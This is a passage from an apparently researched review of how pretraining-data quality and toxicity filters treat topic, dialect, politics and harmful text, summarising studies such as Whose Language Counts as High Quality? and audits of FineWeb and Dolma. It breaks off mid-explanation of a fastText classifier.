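Each filter kept 15% of the corpus overall. FineWeb-Edu's figure of 3.8 for science therefore means it kept more than half of the science text, while 0.2 for entertainment means it kept about 3%. In line with the rewriting experiment, it most favoured the "knowledge article" format, which the team defines as neutral writing from a moderated platform such as Wikipedia or another reputable source.

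DCLM's filter, by contrast, increases the share of comment sections and creative writing, probably because half of its reference set comes from a Reddit forum. A filter that selects for form therefore doesn't always favor formal writing, and the profane post defending the stammerer might score better with DCLM than with FineWeb-Edu. *Nemotron-CC* found that the two classifiers also differ on individual documents. Of the pages in one crawl that at least one of them rated as high quality, both chose only 10.1%.

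Even filters that use the same rubric can favor different subjects. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) applied FineWeb-Edu's scale to Romanian pages, with a different language model as the rater. Food and dining made up a similar share of the Romanian and English corpora before filtering, but the Romanian filter increased that share while the English one reduced it. The pages and the raters both differed, so the cause is uncertain.

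Reference sets have a similar influence. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, no single reference set produced the best models on every task. Classifiers trained on different sets also gave their lowest scores to quite different kinds of text, so there is no category of bad text that they all detect.

### How much topic and format explain

Wettig and colleagues tested how much of a filter's benefit comes from the mix of categories it selects. They copied the proportions of topics and formats in each filter's selection, but filled each category with randomly chosen pages. They then trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on these imitations and averaged their accuracy over nine tasks. The share of the filter's benefit that an imitation recovers is

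$$R = \frac{A_{mix} - A_{base}}{A_{filter} - A_{base}}$$

where *A* is average accuracy with the imitation, with unfiltered data and with the real filter. For FineWeb-Edu the three values were 53.8%, 51.6% and 54.2%, which Wettig and colleagues report as 84% of the benefit. Copying only the topics recovered 29%, and copying only the formats 33%. For DCLM, topics and formats together recovered just 35%.

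These percentages describe task performance, not the quality scores. A filter could choose very unusual pages within each category without improving task performance, and FineWeb-Edu's filter seems to do so. Perplexity on ordinary web text was 12.1 for the model trained on unfiltered data, 12.9 for the one trained on the imitation's data and 14.7 for the one trained on the real filter's data. So most of the filter's effect on the text comes from its choices among pages with the same topic and format.

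Quality filters still improved accuracy when the team fixed the proportions of topics and formats at values chosen to suit the tasks. Models trained on random pages had an average accuracy of 54.6%, compared with 56.2% for pages with high FineWeb-Edu scores and 56.1% for pages with high DCLM scores. The team suggests that the filters may respond to spelling or factual errors, which the topic and format labels don't record.

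There is also evidence that ratings for educational value measure more than style. In the earlier *QuRating* study, Wettig and colleagues found no strong correlation between GPT-3.5's ratings for the two. They then trained models on texts chosen by each criterion. Selecting for style raised average accuracy from 44.9% to 45.0%, while selecting for educational value raised it to 46.7%. If the educational ratings had measured only style, the two selections should have produced similar models.

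*CuraWeb* (2026) builds the distinction into its rubric. The rater scores writing, coherence, completeness and logic separately from knowledge, educational value, practical helpfulness and reasoning, and scores safety on its own. The rubric calls the second group "value-oriented", but "value" here refers to usefulness, not moral values.

Quality scores therefore depend on subject as well as presentation, and they also differ between pages that share a topic and a format.

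### Why subject is not stance

A filter that selects for certain subjects can appear to select for certain values. FineWeb-Edu's filter removes almost all adult content, but it also removes nearly all text about games and entertainment. This may reflect the fact that schools don't teach these topics, rather than a moral judgment. DCLM's filter, by contrast, slightly increases the share of adult content.

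The topic labels don't show what a page endorses. "Politics" covers campaigns, protests and activism on every side, so a page urging a crowd to burn down a courthouse gets the same label as one urging it to go home. The format labels reveal slightly more about intent because they include a page's purpose. Both filters reduce the share of product pages, which exist to sell something. But no format label distinguishes informing from inciting, or a deceptive essay from an honest one.

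Sensitivity to subject can even help a harmful text. The genocide-denial essay is about history, and its footnotes might earn it the label "academic writing". FineWeb-Edu's filter roughly quadruples the shares of that topic and that format. The post defending the stammerer belongs to social life and comment sections, whose shares the filter cuts by half or more. The filter also favours health, the topic of the burn advice, although the advice's grammar counts against it. These figures are averages for whole categories and do not predict the score of any one document.

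Let *s(f, t, v)* be the score of a text with form *f*, subject *t* and stance *v*. The rewriting experiment compares *s(f₁, t, v)* with *s(f₂, t, v)*, apart from the changes of voice described above. The category figures compare scores across subjects, averaged over whatever forms and stances occur on the web. Settling whether the filters respond to values would require comparing *s(f, t, v₁)* with *s(f, t, v₂)*, which neither Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz nor the *Organize the Web* team did.

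Subject and stance sometimes overlap. As with insults, a classifier could learn to mark down the talk of hoaxes and staged photographs typical of massacre denial, but it would also mark down a historian's refutation for using the same words.

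## The social preferences built into quality scores

A quality score can favour some people's writing over others' even if it doesn't depend on what a text endorses. A police force that required recruits to be at least 180 centimetres tall would admit far more men than women, although the test measures only height. A filter embodies a social preference if it keeps a larger share of the text that some groups write, or that expresses some views, than of other text. It detects a value only if its score changes with what a text endorses while form and subject stay the same.

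In the earlier notation, where *v* is a text's stance, the average score of the texts that a group *g* writes is

$$\bar{s}_g = E[\,s(f,t,v) \mid g\,]$$

Even if a filter's score does not depend on the values a text carries, average scores can differ between two groups that write in different registers or about different topics. A gap between groups is therefore evidence of how the filter treats those groups, but not evidence that it responds to values.

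### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Much of the research on these gaps builds on *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), in which Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description. It is a resemblance filter that compares text with Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. The rebuilt filter classified 91.7% of unseen texts correctly.

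To compare writers from different backgrounds within one genre, the team collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. They matched the schools to census and education records and averaged the quality scores for each of the 968 schools with usable data. They then estimated the effect of each characteristic, holding the others constant. The table lists the significant effects.

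| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Entirely urban county instead of entirely rural | +6.9 |
| 10 points more adults with a degree | +0.6 |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

Most of these effects are small, but they add up. Suppose two public schools are the same size. One is in a fully urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home is worth $800,000. The other is in a fully rural county, in an area where 20% of adults have degrees and the median home is worth $100,000. The estimates put the first school's average quality score about 12 points higher. Even so, all the characteristics together account for only 14% of the variation between schools.

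The finding about wealth is the least secure. When Gururangan and colleagues added the racial make-up of each school to the analysis, home values no longer had a significant effect. When they instead added the Republican share of the 2016 vote, neither home values nor rural location had a significant effect, and a Republican share ten percentage points higher was associated with a score about one point lower. Adult education, school size and public status remained significant in every version. They consider wealth and geography a more plausible explanation of student writing than parents' politics, but the variables are too closely correlated for the regression to show which explanation is right. The vote share also describes the county rather than what the students argued.

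The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the study as showing that such filters tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. This summarises the main result fairly, but that result is based on one kind of amateur journalism from one country.

Subject made a larger difference than location. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using the first or second person lowered the score by 5. The team identified topics from vocabulary alone, so an article supporting Trump and one attacking him would probably count as the same topic.

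### Truth, skill and literary merit

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with three human standards of quality, of which factual reliability is the closest to values. They scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference between the two groups' score distributions (p = 0.085).

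The samples are large, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain this result. If the test used all the articles, the p-value implies that the shares of reliable and unreliable articles scoring above any cut-off differ by no more than about two percentage points. However, the ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet also publishes accurate articles, such as match reports. Even a filter that detected falsehood would therefore show a smaller gap here than on articles checked individually.

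An article alleging that the German government was starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93, and one that treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a government deception scored 0.98. A student newspaper's interview with a school leaver, who tells younger pupils to "keep your head up because you are almost there", scored 0.001. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they are not evidence of how common such scores are.

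The second standard was the grade that examiners gave to 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. Grades correlated only weakly with quality scores (r = 0.12). The essay question affected quality scores far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, compared with 0.04 for essays on whether students should learn ideas or facts.

The third was the Pulitzer Prize. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and lower even than a collection of self-published fiction.

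Only the factuality comparison bears on values, and it concerns truth, not cruelty or incitement. The differences between schools are mainly about class and place, the essay results about subject and skill, and the Pulitzer results about genre. None of the comparisons is between two texts with opposite stances.

### Whose websites the filters remove

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their owner. They extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location from that page, then ran ten filters on another page from the same site: five that score resemblance to reference text, one set of rules and four language checks.

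For the scoring filters, the table covers a developer who keeps only the top-scoring tenth of pages and one who removes only the bottom tenth. If the filters treated all occupations alike, every figure would be about 10%.

| Reference set | Kept most often | Removed most often |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
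| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
| Wikipedia | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

The Wikipedia classifier also removed 20% of the pages of people who described themselves as "momma". None of this looks like a moral judgment. Wikipedia has many articles about opera and few about house inspections, so the classifier learned to score pages about opera higher.

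Lucy and colleagues found a small but significant link between quality scores and the prestige of an occupation. Other results do not fit a simple preference for the powerful. Every filter scored individuals' sites higher than organisations' sites overall, and nearly all still did when the team compared sites on the same topic. The team had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. The team also found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its economic output.

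Location mattered most for the language checks. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained passages in another language, and others were in English but full of foreign names. Topic often affected the quality classifiers more than location or the type of owner did.

Regional gaps in a finished corpus are harder to interpret. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) reports that the amount of text on cultural topics in FineWeb and FineWeb2 varies more than a hundredfold between world regions. Filters may contribute, but so do large differences in how much each region publishes online.

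### Dialect and slang under newer filters

The filters in these two studies predate those behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente et al., 2025) tested both of the newer filters, along with QuRating and 13 others, on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans use. The study compared web texts that a dialect classifier assigned to this variety with an equal number that it assigned to White Mainstream English. Of the 16 filters, 13 gave the African American Language texts lower scores on average. The 13 include a toxicity filter, in line with earlier findings of racial bias in such filters.

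The finished corpora show a similar pattern. The dialect classifier labeled 0.03% of FineWeb's documents as African American Language, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's, about a thirtieth of that share. FineWeb-Edu is a filtered version of FineWeb, so its educational filter probably caused the drop.

These figures depend on a dialect classifier that was built for tweets and works poorly on web pages. Native speakers checked a sample of the C4 texts it had picked out and found features of the dialect in 45% of those with the lowest confidence scores, but in only 23% of those with the highest. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The comparison of the 16 filters used only texts with a high confidence score, so part of the gap may reflect a penalty for keyword lists. The two groups of texts also differed in length and were not matched by subject.

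Poor coverage of a group's language is a separate problem from hostility towards the group. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang and measured how well models trained on 25 different data mixes predicted them. Models that predicted the slang better tended to show more anti-queer bias on another test, though the correlation was weak and could be due to chance (r = −0.34, p = 0.09).

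Veloso and colleagues suspect that much of the text about queer people in these mixes is hostile or comes from outsiders. When they trained one model further on their own harmless sentences, it became better at the slang and less biased. A filter that removed text containing the slang would remove both friendly and hostile uses, and its effect on a model would depend on the balance between them.

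### Political lean in open corpora

A filter could also favour one side in politics. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) drew random samples from several open corpora and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Well over 90% were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus.

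Each Olmo model is pretrained on a broad mix for most of the training and a more heavily filtered one for the last part. The ratios for Olmo 2 come from the document counts in the study.

| Corpus | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Olmo 2, broad mix | 4.26% | 1.55% | 2.75 |
| Olmo 2, more filtered mix | 5.27% | 1.69% | 3.12 |
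| Olmo 3, broad mix | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, more filtered mix | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |

In Olmo 2, the more filtered mix leans further left than the broad one, but in Olmo 3 it leans slightly less to the left. Even a consistent shift would not show that a quality filter had caused it, because the mixes also draw on different sources.

Ceron and colleagues suggest that curation has a limited effect on political content, because the four main corpora they studied take similar positions on eight policy issues. But the study did not include an unfiltered crawl, and the corpora would also resemble one another if all the filters pushed text in the same direction. A direct test would classify the political positions in the same pool of pages before and after quality filtering.

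The finding that most politically slanted documents lean left seems fairly reliable. On a set of news articles with human labels, the classifier identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so it may well understate the imbalance. In a second check, between 80% and 86% of the politically slanted documents that the team could trace to a known news outlet came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the team's list (79%) counted as left-leaning.

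Even if filtering were proven to change this balance, that would not show that a filter detects political views, because newspapers might lean left and score well for their prose.

### Every selection favours something

Gururangan and colleagues accept that no alternative to these quality filters is free of preferences. They argue that anyone who builds a corpus adopts a language ideology, a sociolinguistic term for the often unspoken beliefs about language that people use to justify its social role. A corpus that suits one purpose may be wrong for another, so they think no corpus is truly general-purpose.

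A social preference is not necessarily a reason to reject a filter. Favouring textbooks over gossip makes sense for a science tutor, but less sense for a model that must also understand a patient describing symptoms in dialect. To weigh such drawbacks, developers need to know what their filter removes. Gururangan and colleagues therefore ask them to document their criteria and test filters for common biases.

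Ceron and colleagues also recommend documentation, and do not call for equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text. They argue that complete neutrality would mean giving equal room to every opinion, including defenses of Nazism.

Keeping more of a group's text doesn't always benefit the group. Lucy and colleagues note that some writers would prefer to keep their work out of training data. Deas and colleagues found that native speakers of African American Language thought 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were posts by companies imitating the dialect, and adding more of those would teach a model a caricature.

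Every quality filter may embody some preference, but that doesn't show that filters select for good values, because a score can reflect a preference without responding to what a text endorses. Suppose developers corrected the GPT-3 filter by adding points to every article from a poor rural area until the average gap disappeared. Articles within each area would keep their order, and a polished piece of disinformation from a rural newspaper would gain exactly as many points as a student's kind advice from the same area.

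## How much harmful text passes quality filters

If a filter's preferences had nothing to do with harm, it would keep the same share of harmful text as of text in general. Comparing the two shares is therefore a test of independence. Let *K* mean that the filter keeps a text, and *H* that the text is harmful by some stated criterion. The test uses the ratio

$$C = \frac{P(K \mid H)}{P(K)} = \frac{P(H \mid K)}{P(H)}$$

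The two fractions are equal by Bayes' rule. The left one is the rate at which harmful text passes the filter divided by the rate at which all text passes. The right one is the harmful share of the corpus after filtering divided by the share before. If *C* is 1, filtering leaves the harmful share unchanged. The share falls if *C* is below 1 and rises if *C* is above 1.

This ratio is more informative than the amount of harmful text removed. FineWeb-Edu's filter discards 92% of FineWeb, so it would discard about 92% of the harmful text even if its scores were random. If a model trains on a fixed number of tokens, the amount of harmful text in its training is still proportional to that text's share of the filtered data.

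### Two filters that concentrated flagged sentences

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured both survival rates for two resemblance filters. One used Wikipedia as its reference set, and the other used OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. They counted a sentence as harmful if a word list or a toxicity classifier flagged it.

| Reference set | All sentences kept | Flagged sentences kept | *C* |
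|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% | 1.06 |
| OpenWebText | 55% | 69.3% | 1.26 |

Both filters removed some flagged sentences, but they removed a larger share of the unflagged ones. The results for the separate detectors imply that about 2.6% to 3.9% of the material was flagged before filtering. If the share was 3%, the Wikipedia filter raised it to 3.2% and the OpenWebText filter raised it to 3.8%.

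Stranisci and Hardmeier give the Wikipedia result as 93.5% in their prose but 90.5% in their table, in both the 2025 preprint and the version published in 2026. The higher figure would make *C* 1.10, which would not change the direction of the result.

Because most of the harmful sentences survive, they conclude that quality is not a proxy for safety. That reason is weak by itself, since a filter that keeps 85% of all text will keep most of almost any category, and one that keeps 10% will remove most harmful text even if it doesn't respond to harm. *C* was above 1 for both filters, which supports their conclusion better.

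Even a reliable estimate of *C* would not show whether a filter responds to values. In the earlier example of posts and essays, a filter that scored only form cut the harmful share from 1.8% to 0.4%, a *C* of about 0.2. Conversely, a filter might penalise cruelty but still have a *C* of 1 because it favours genres in which cruelty is common. To separate the effect of values from those of genre and subject, researchers would have to compute *C* among texts of the same genre and subject, but Stranisci and Hardmeier pooled all texts.

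### What the flags recorded

The detectors were two word lists and three toxicity classifiers. About two-thirds of all flags came from the word list that C4's developers used to drop pages. Its most frequent matches included "sex", "porn" and "nude". The other list came from research on hate speech, and its most frequent matches included "slave", "of white" and "married to".

A sentence saying that an actor was married to a director could therefore count as harmful. Wikipedia biographies contain many such sentences, so a filter that uses Wikipedia as its reference set should tend to keep them. This second list produced only about one in eight flags, but the longer list has a similar problem, since a page about sex education or a nude scene in a film would match it.

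The detectors also disagreed with one another. The classifier profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that a classifier trained on the Jigsaw comments flagged. Different detectors could have produced a different *C*.

The sample contains only sentences that name a person with an entry in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, so it would not include abuse of private people, such as the mockery of the stammerer. Text about well-known people is also more likely to be biography, news or film criticism, all of which resemble the reference sets.

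The filters judged whole documents but the detectors flagged single sentences, so one coarse joke in a long magazine article counted as a surviving harmful sentence if the article passed. Each filter was also a crude linear classifier that hashed all words into 1,000 groups, so a slur shared its group with many harmless words. Such a classifier would have trouble learning to avoid slurs even if the reference set contained none.

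The experiment is therefore good evidence that these two filters do not remove sensitive wording, but little evidence that they prefer cruel text to kind text.

### Toxic documents with high quality scores

In an older study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues covered more text and scored whole documents for both properties. They analysed a version of C4 without the bad-word filter and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, research papers, legal texts and code.

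Their quality score came from the classifier used for Google's PaLM and GLaM models, which scored text by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Their toxicity score came from Perspective API, a public classifier trained on forum comments that people had rated for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity.

In both corpora, highly toxic documents had higher average quality scores than documents with little toxicity. When Longpre and colleagues divided the documents by quality instead, the high-quality and low-quality groups hardly differed in profanity, toxicity or sexual content. Highly toxic documents may have been too few to move the average. We would expect this pattern if *C* were about 1, although the study compared averages and not survival rates.

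Books are a likely explanation, because they had the highest quality scores in the Pile after Wikipedia but contained far more profane, toxic and sexual material than the other sources. Longpre and colleagues point out that books are usually well edited but also include strong language and erotic subjects. Biomedical papers, other academic papers and code all scored low on quality, so a strict cut-off on this score would remove many harmless research papers before it removed explicit novels.

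Length may also contribute. Highly toxic documents were 2.5 times as long as the average in C4 and 3.5 times as long in the Pile, and a long document has more room for an offensive passage. High-quality documents in C4 were also somewhat longer than average.

Longpre and colleagues stress that their labels "toxic" and "quality" reflect only what the classifiers flagged, not how a human reader would judge the text. A novel whose villain uses slurs can get the same toxicity score as a pamphlet that uses them in earnest. These results therefore don't show that the quality classifier favoured morally harmful writing.

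The measured share of toxic text in a corpus also depends heavily on the cut-off score. Perspective's documentation recommends a cut-off between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the purpose. About 5% of C4 scores above 0.9, 24% above 0.5 and 39% above 0.3.

### What audits found in finished corpora

Later audits looked for harmful text in corpora that developers had already filtered. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) classified pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) searched Dolma for extremist text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) ran a safety classifier over part of the Dolma 3 training mix.

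| Corpus | Filters already applied | What counted as harmful | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | None | Promotes one of five kinds of harm | 4.1% |
| C4 | Rules and a bad-word list | Same | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | Address blocklist and rules | Same | 3.9% |
| Dolma | Toxicity classifiers | Extremist narratives or hate speech | About 0.05% |
| Dolma 3 mix | Rules and a learned quality filter | Rated 3 or more on a 0–5 scale of unsafety | 4.7% |

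The highest figure, for the Dolma 3 mix, is more than ninety times the lowest, for Dolma, but the criteria behind them are too different to compare how harmful the two datasets are. A page with a crude stereotype can reach level 3 on the safety scale without containing anything an expert on extremism would consider extremist.

The filters differ as much as the criteria. In their survey of technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier list Dolma among the corpora with a toxicity classifier but not among those with a learned quality filter. Of the corpora in the table, only the Dolma 3 mix has passed a quality classifier. The figures for the other corpora measure how much harmful text gets past rules, word lists, blocklists and toxicity filters.

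### Pages that promote harm and pages that discuss it

Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label a million pages from each of the three corpora, separating text that promotes harm from text that only discusses it. Most word lists and toxicity classifiers are not designed to make this distinction. A page is "toxic" if it promotes harm, for example by endorsing terrorism, spreading false health claims or romanticising suicide. It is "topical" if it discusses such subjects neutrally or critically, as news reports, medical guidance and academic studies do. The court ruling in the earlier example would be topical, and the manifesto posted with approval would be toxic.

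The left half of the table shows toxic pages as a share of the whole corpus. The right half, calculated from the published percentages, shows them as a share of the toxic and topical pages combined in each category.

| Kind of harm | Toxic, Common Crawl | Toxic, C4 | Toxic, FineWeb | Toxic share within category, Common Crawl | Same, C4 | Same, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 14% | 10% | 8% |
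| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22% | 24% | 22% |
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 81% | 50% | 39% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 57% | 37% | 27% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 69% | 36% | 55% |
| All | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 55% | 24% | 27% |

FineWeb has almost the same total share of harmful pages as unfiltered Common Crawl, but a different mix. Toxic sexual pages are less than half as common in FineWeb. The other four categories add up to 2.1% in Common Crawl and 3.4% in FineWeb, counting some pages more than once. Pages that promote misinformation, conspiracy theories or political radicalisation, which Mendu and colleagues call ideological harm, are two to three times as common in FineWeb.

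Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower totals in C4 and FineWeb to keyword filters for hateful and sexual terms. This explanation fits C4, but FineWeb has no such filter. FineWeb's blocklist of adult sites could explain its drop in sexual material.

A change in the mix of subjects probably explains part of the rise in the other categories. Mendu and colleagues found that FineWeb and C4 contain more news, health, law and social topics than Common Crawl, and fewer shopping pages. Removing shopping pages raises the share of every other kind of page, harmful or not. The share of topical pages rose even more steeply, from 3.4% in Common Crawl to 10.6% in FineWeb.

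The right half of the table comes closer to holding subject constant. For sexual content and illegal activities, filtered corpora contain much less promotion relative to discussion. One possible reason is that rules remove pages selling drugs or stolen data because they are often written like adverts, with short lines and repeated phrases. Ideological harm shows no such shift, with toxic pages making up between a fifth and a quarter of the category in all three corpora. A false article about vaccines can have the same layout and sentence structure as an accurate one, so rules about layout cannot separate them.

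This comparison is rough because the corpora draw on different crawls and the published percentages are rounded, which matters when a figure is as low as 0.2%. GPT-4o also labelled as toxic some pages that only reported someone else's hateful statements. Such errors would inflate FineWeb's toxic count most, since it has by far the most topical pages.

### Extremist text in Dolma

Nikolaev and Mattheis used a narrower criterion and checked some of their results by hand. They randomly sampled 200,000 documents from Dolma and asked four language models whether each document was extremist, using three definitions of extremism. The British government's definition focuses on ideologies of violence, hatred or intolerance that aim to destroy rights or democracy. J. M. Berger's focuses on the belief that one's own group can succeed only through hostile action against another. Alex Schmid's lists typical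 traits, such as intolerance and a readiness to use political violence.

Gemma 4 initially flagged 195 documents under the British definition, while Llama 3.3 flagged 1,356 under Berger's. Nikolaev and Mattheis then had GPT-4o mini recheck every flagged document. It confirmed 150 of Gemma's and 286 of Llama's, which reduced the difference from sevenfold to less than twofold.

Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then read 30 of the confirmed documents, ten for each definition, and went through them on three separate days.

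| What the document was | Number |
|---|---|
| Right-wing extremist, including two calls for violence | 9 |
| Left-wing extremist | 1 |
| Hate speech without an extremist narrative | 6 |
| News article about extremism or terrorism | 4 |
| Violent or highly partisan, but not extremist | 4 |
| Political text from an unfamiliar local context | 4 |
| Text that makes extremist ideas seem normal | 1 |
| Unproblematic | 1 |

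About half of the 30 were therefore extremist or hateful. Nikolaev and Mattheis apply this proportion to the confirmed documents and estimate that the sample contains about 100 such texts, or one in 2,000. At that rate, Dolma's roughly five billion non-code documents would include about 2.5 million. Nikolaev and Mattheis more cautiously estimate hundreds of thousands, which allows for a tenfold overcount.

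The hand-checking stage is the least secure part of the estimate. Sixteen hits in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 70%. The count could also be too low because nobody checked the documents the models hadn't flagged, so Nikolaev and Mattheis present it as a lower bound.

The 16 extremist or hateful documents all came from different websites, and many were comments on message boards or general information sites. Most of the plainly extremist sites contributed only one document each to the sample, so a blocklist of known sites would have caught few of these texts. One exception was Kiwi Farms, a notorious discussion board, which contributed five documents.

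None of the 30 texts promoted jihadist extremism. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms may remove such material more strictly because many of the organisations behind it are on official terrorism lists. If so, a corpus can contain less of it because platforms deleted it before the crawl, not because the corpus filters removed it.

Documents that make extremist ideas seem normal are the hardest to catch. Writers often design them to stay within a platform's rules, so they differ from other texts in the writer's aim rather than in vocabulary. On intent more generally, Graf and colleagues (2026) found that filters removed planted misleading comments at about the same rate as ordinary ones.

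### Safety ratings in corpora filtered for quality

FineWeb-Edu and the Dolma 3 mix have both passed a learned quality filter, and researchers have rated documents from both with the same safety scale. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, wrote the scale. A rater gives each text the highest level that applies to any part of it:

- Level 0 is suitable for everyone, including children.
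- Level 1 covers mild profanity and casual references to alcohol.
- Level 2 covers minor insults, controversial topics and mild medical or legal advice without professional backing.
- Level 3 covers stereotypes, suggestive material and brief mentions of crimes or self-harm.
- Level 4 covers strong profanity, extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories and encouragement of violence.
- Level 5 covers hate speech, violent threats, instructions for illegal acts and the exposure of private information.

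This scale combines a text's stance, wording and subject in one score. The genocide-denial essay would probably get a 4 as a conspiracy theory, but the profane post defending the stammerer could also get a 4 for its swearing. The court ruling might get a 5 because it quotes a call to kill, unless the rater allowed for the quotation. Even the correct advice about burns could get a 2 because it is medical advice without professional backing.

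Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the safety of a sample of FineWeb, then used a combination of smaller models to rate text in bulk. When they rated text from FineWeb-Edu, they found examples across the whole range from safe to unsafe. The educational filter therefore lets through some text that these models consider unsafe.

A page can get a high rating even if its writer doesn't approve of what it describes. One page that Maini and colleagues rewrote for safer training shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption records the killings and the popularity of such postcards as souvenirs. A schoolteacher might well use the page in a history lesson.

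As a second measure, they counted phrases linked to 14 categories of harm. The list for violent crime includes "murder someone" and "torture for fun", but also "mass shooting" and "gun violence". Journalists and public health researchers often use the last two, so these counts reflect a text's subject at least as much as its stance.

Minder and colleagues applied a classifier that Maini and colleagues had released to a large sample of the Dolma 3 mix, and treated documents at level 3 and above as harmful. That threshold made 4.7% of distinct documents harmful, with 2.7% at level 3, 1.0% at level 4 and 1.0% at level 5. The classifier placed 77.4% of distinct documents at level 0, 9.7% at level 1 and 8.2% at level 2.

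That total is almost certainly too high. When Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 re-rate samples of the flagged documents, it lowered 85% of the ratings at level 3 and 98% of those at level 4. It also rated 61% of the level 5 documents benign, and typical false alarms included safety data sheets and source code. If Claude's ratings are right, flagged documents that belong at level 3 or above make up about 0.5% to 1.8% of the corpus. This estimate excludes harmful documents that the classifier missed.

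Minder and colleagues rated only text in the finished mix, not the documents that the quality filter had discarded. *C* is therefore unknown, and the share before filtering could have been higher or lower than 4.7%.

Flagged documents make up 4.7% of distinct documents but 5.5% of the tokens in the training corpus, which repeats high-scoring documents. If high quality scores went mainly to harmless text, this repetition should have lowered the flagged share of tokens. It evidently did not lower it much, which is weak evidence that harmful text also scores well. However, flagged documents may also be longer than others, which would hide such an effect.

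The four audits report harmful text corpus by corpus, whereas Longpre and colleagues sorted documents by quality score. Existing data would allow a comparison like theirs for a newer filter. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate FineWeb pages for safety, and those pages come from a set that Llama 3 had rated for educational value. Comparing the two ratings page by page would give *C* for an educational cut-off of 3. Repeating the comparison within each topic and format would show how much of *C* comes from harm itself.

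## Whether toxicity filters detect intent or wording

Developers build toxicity filters to catch harmful text, so they are more likely than quality scores to respond to what a writer means. Three common ones are word lists, Perspective API and small classifiers built with fastText, an open-source program for sorting text into categories.

### How each filter reaches a verdict

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the word list C4's developers used was first made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggested queries. A single match is enough to drop a page, so long pages are more likely to be removed. The list removed 8% of documents but 21% of tokens, so the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times as many as the ones that stayed.

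Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, trained Perspective API on labelled online comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make someone leave a discussion. This definition concerns manners and the effect on readers, so even a model that applied it perfectly would not detect the writer's intent.

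Perspective's labels were looser than its definition of toxicity. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report that annotators could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, even if it would not drive anyone away. Perspective also receives no information about who is speaking to whom, and it scores only the first 501 characters of each input, about 80 words.

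Dolma's hate classifier uses fastText and learned from comments that Jigsaw published. In its simplest form, such a classifier gives every word a fixed weight, averages the weights and turns the result into a probability:

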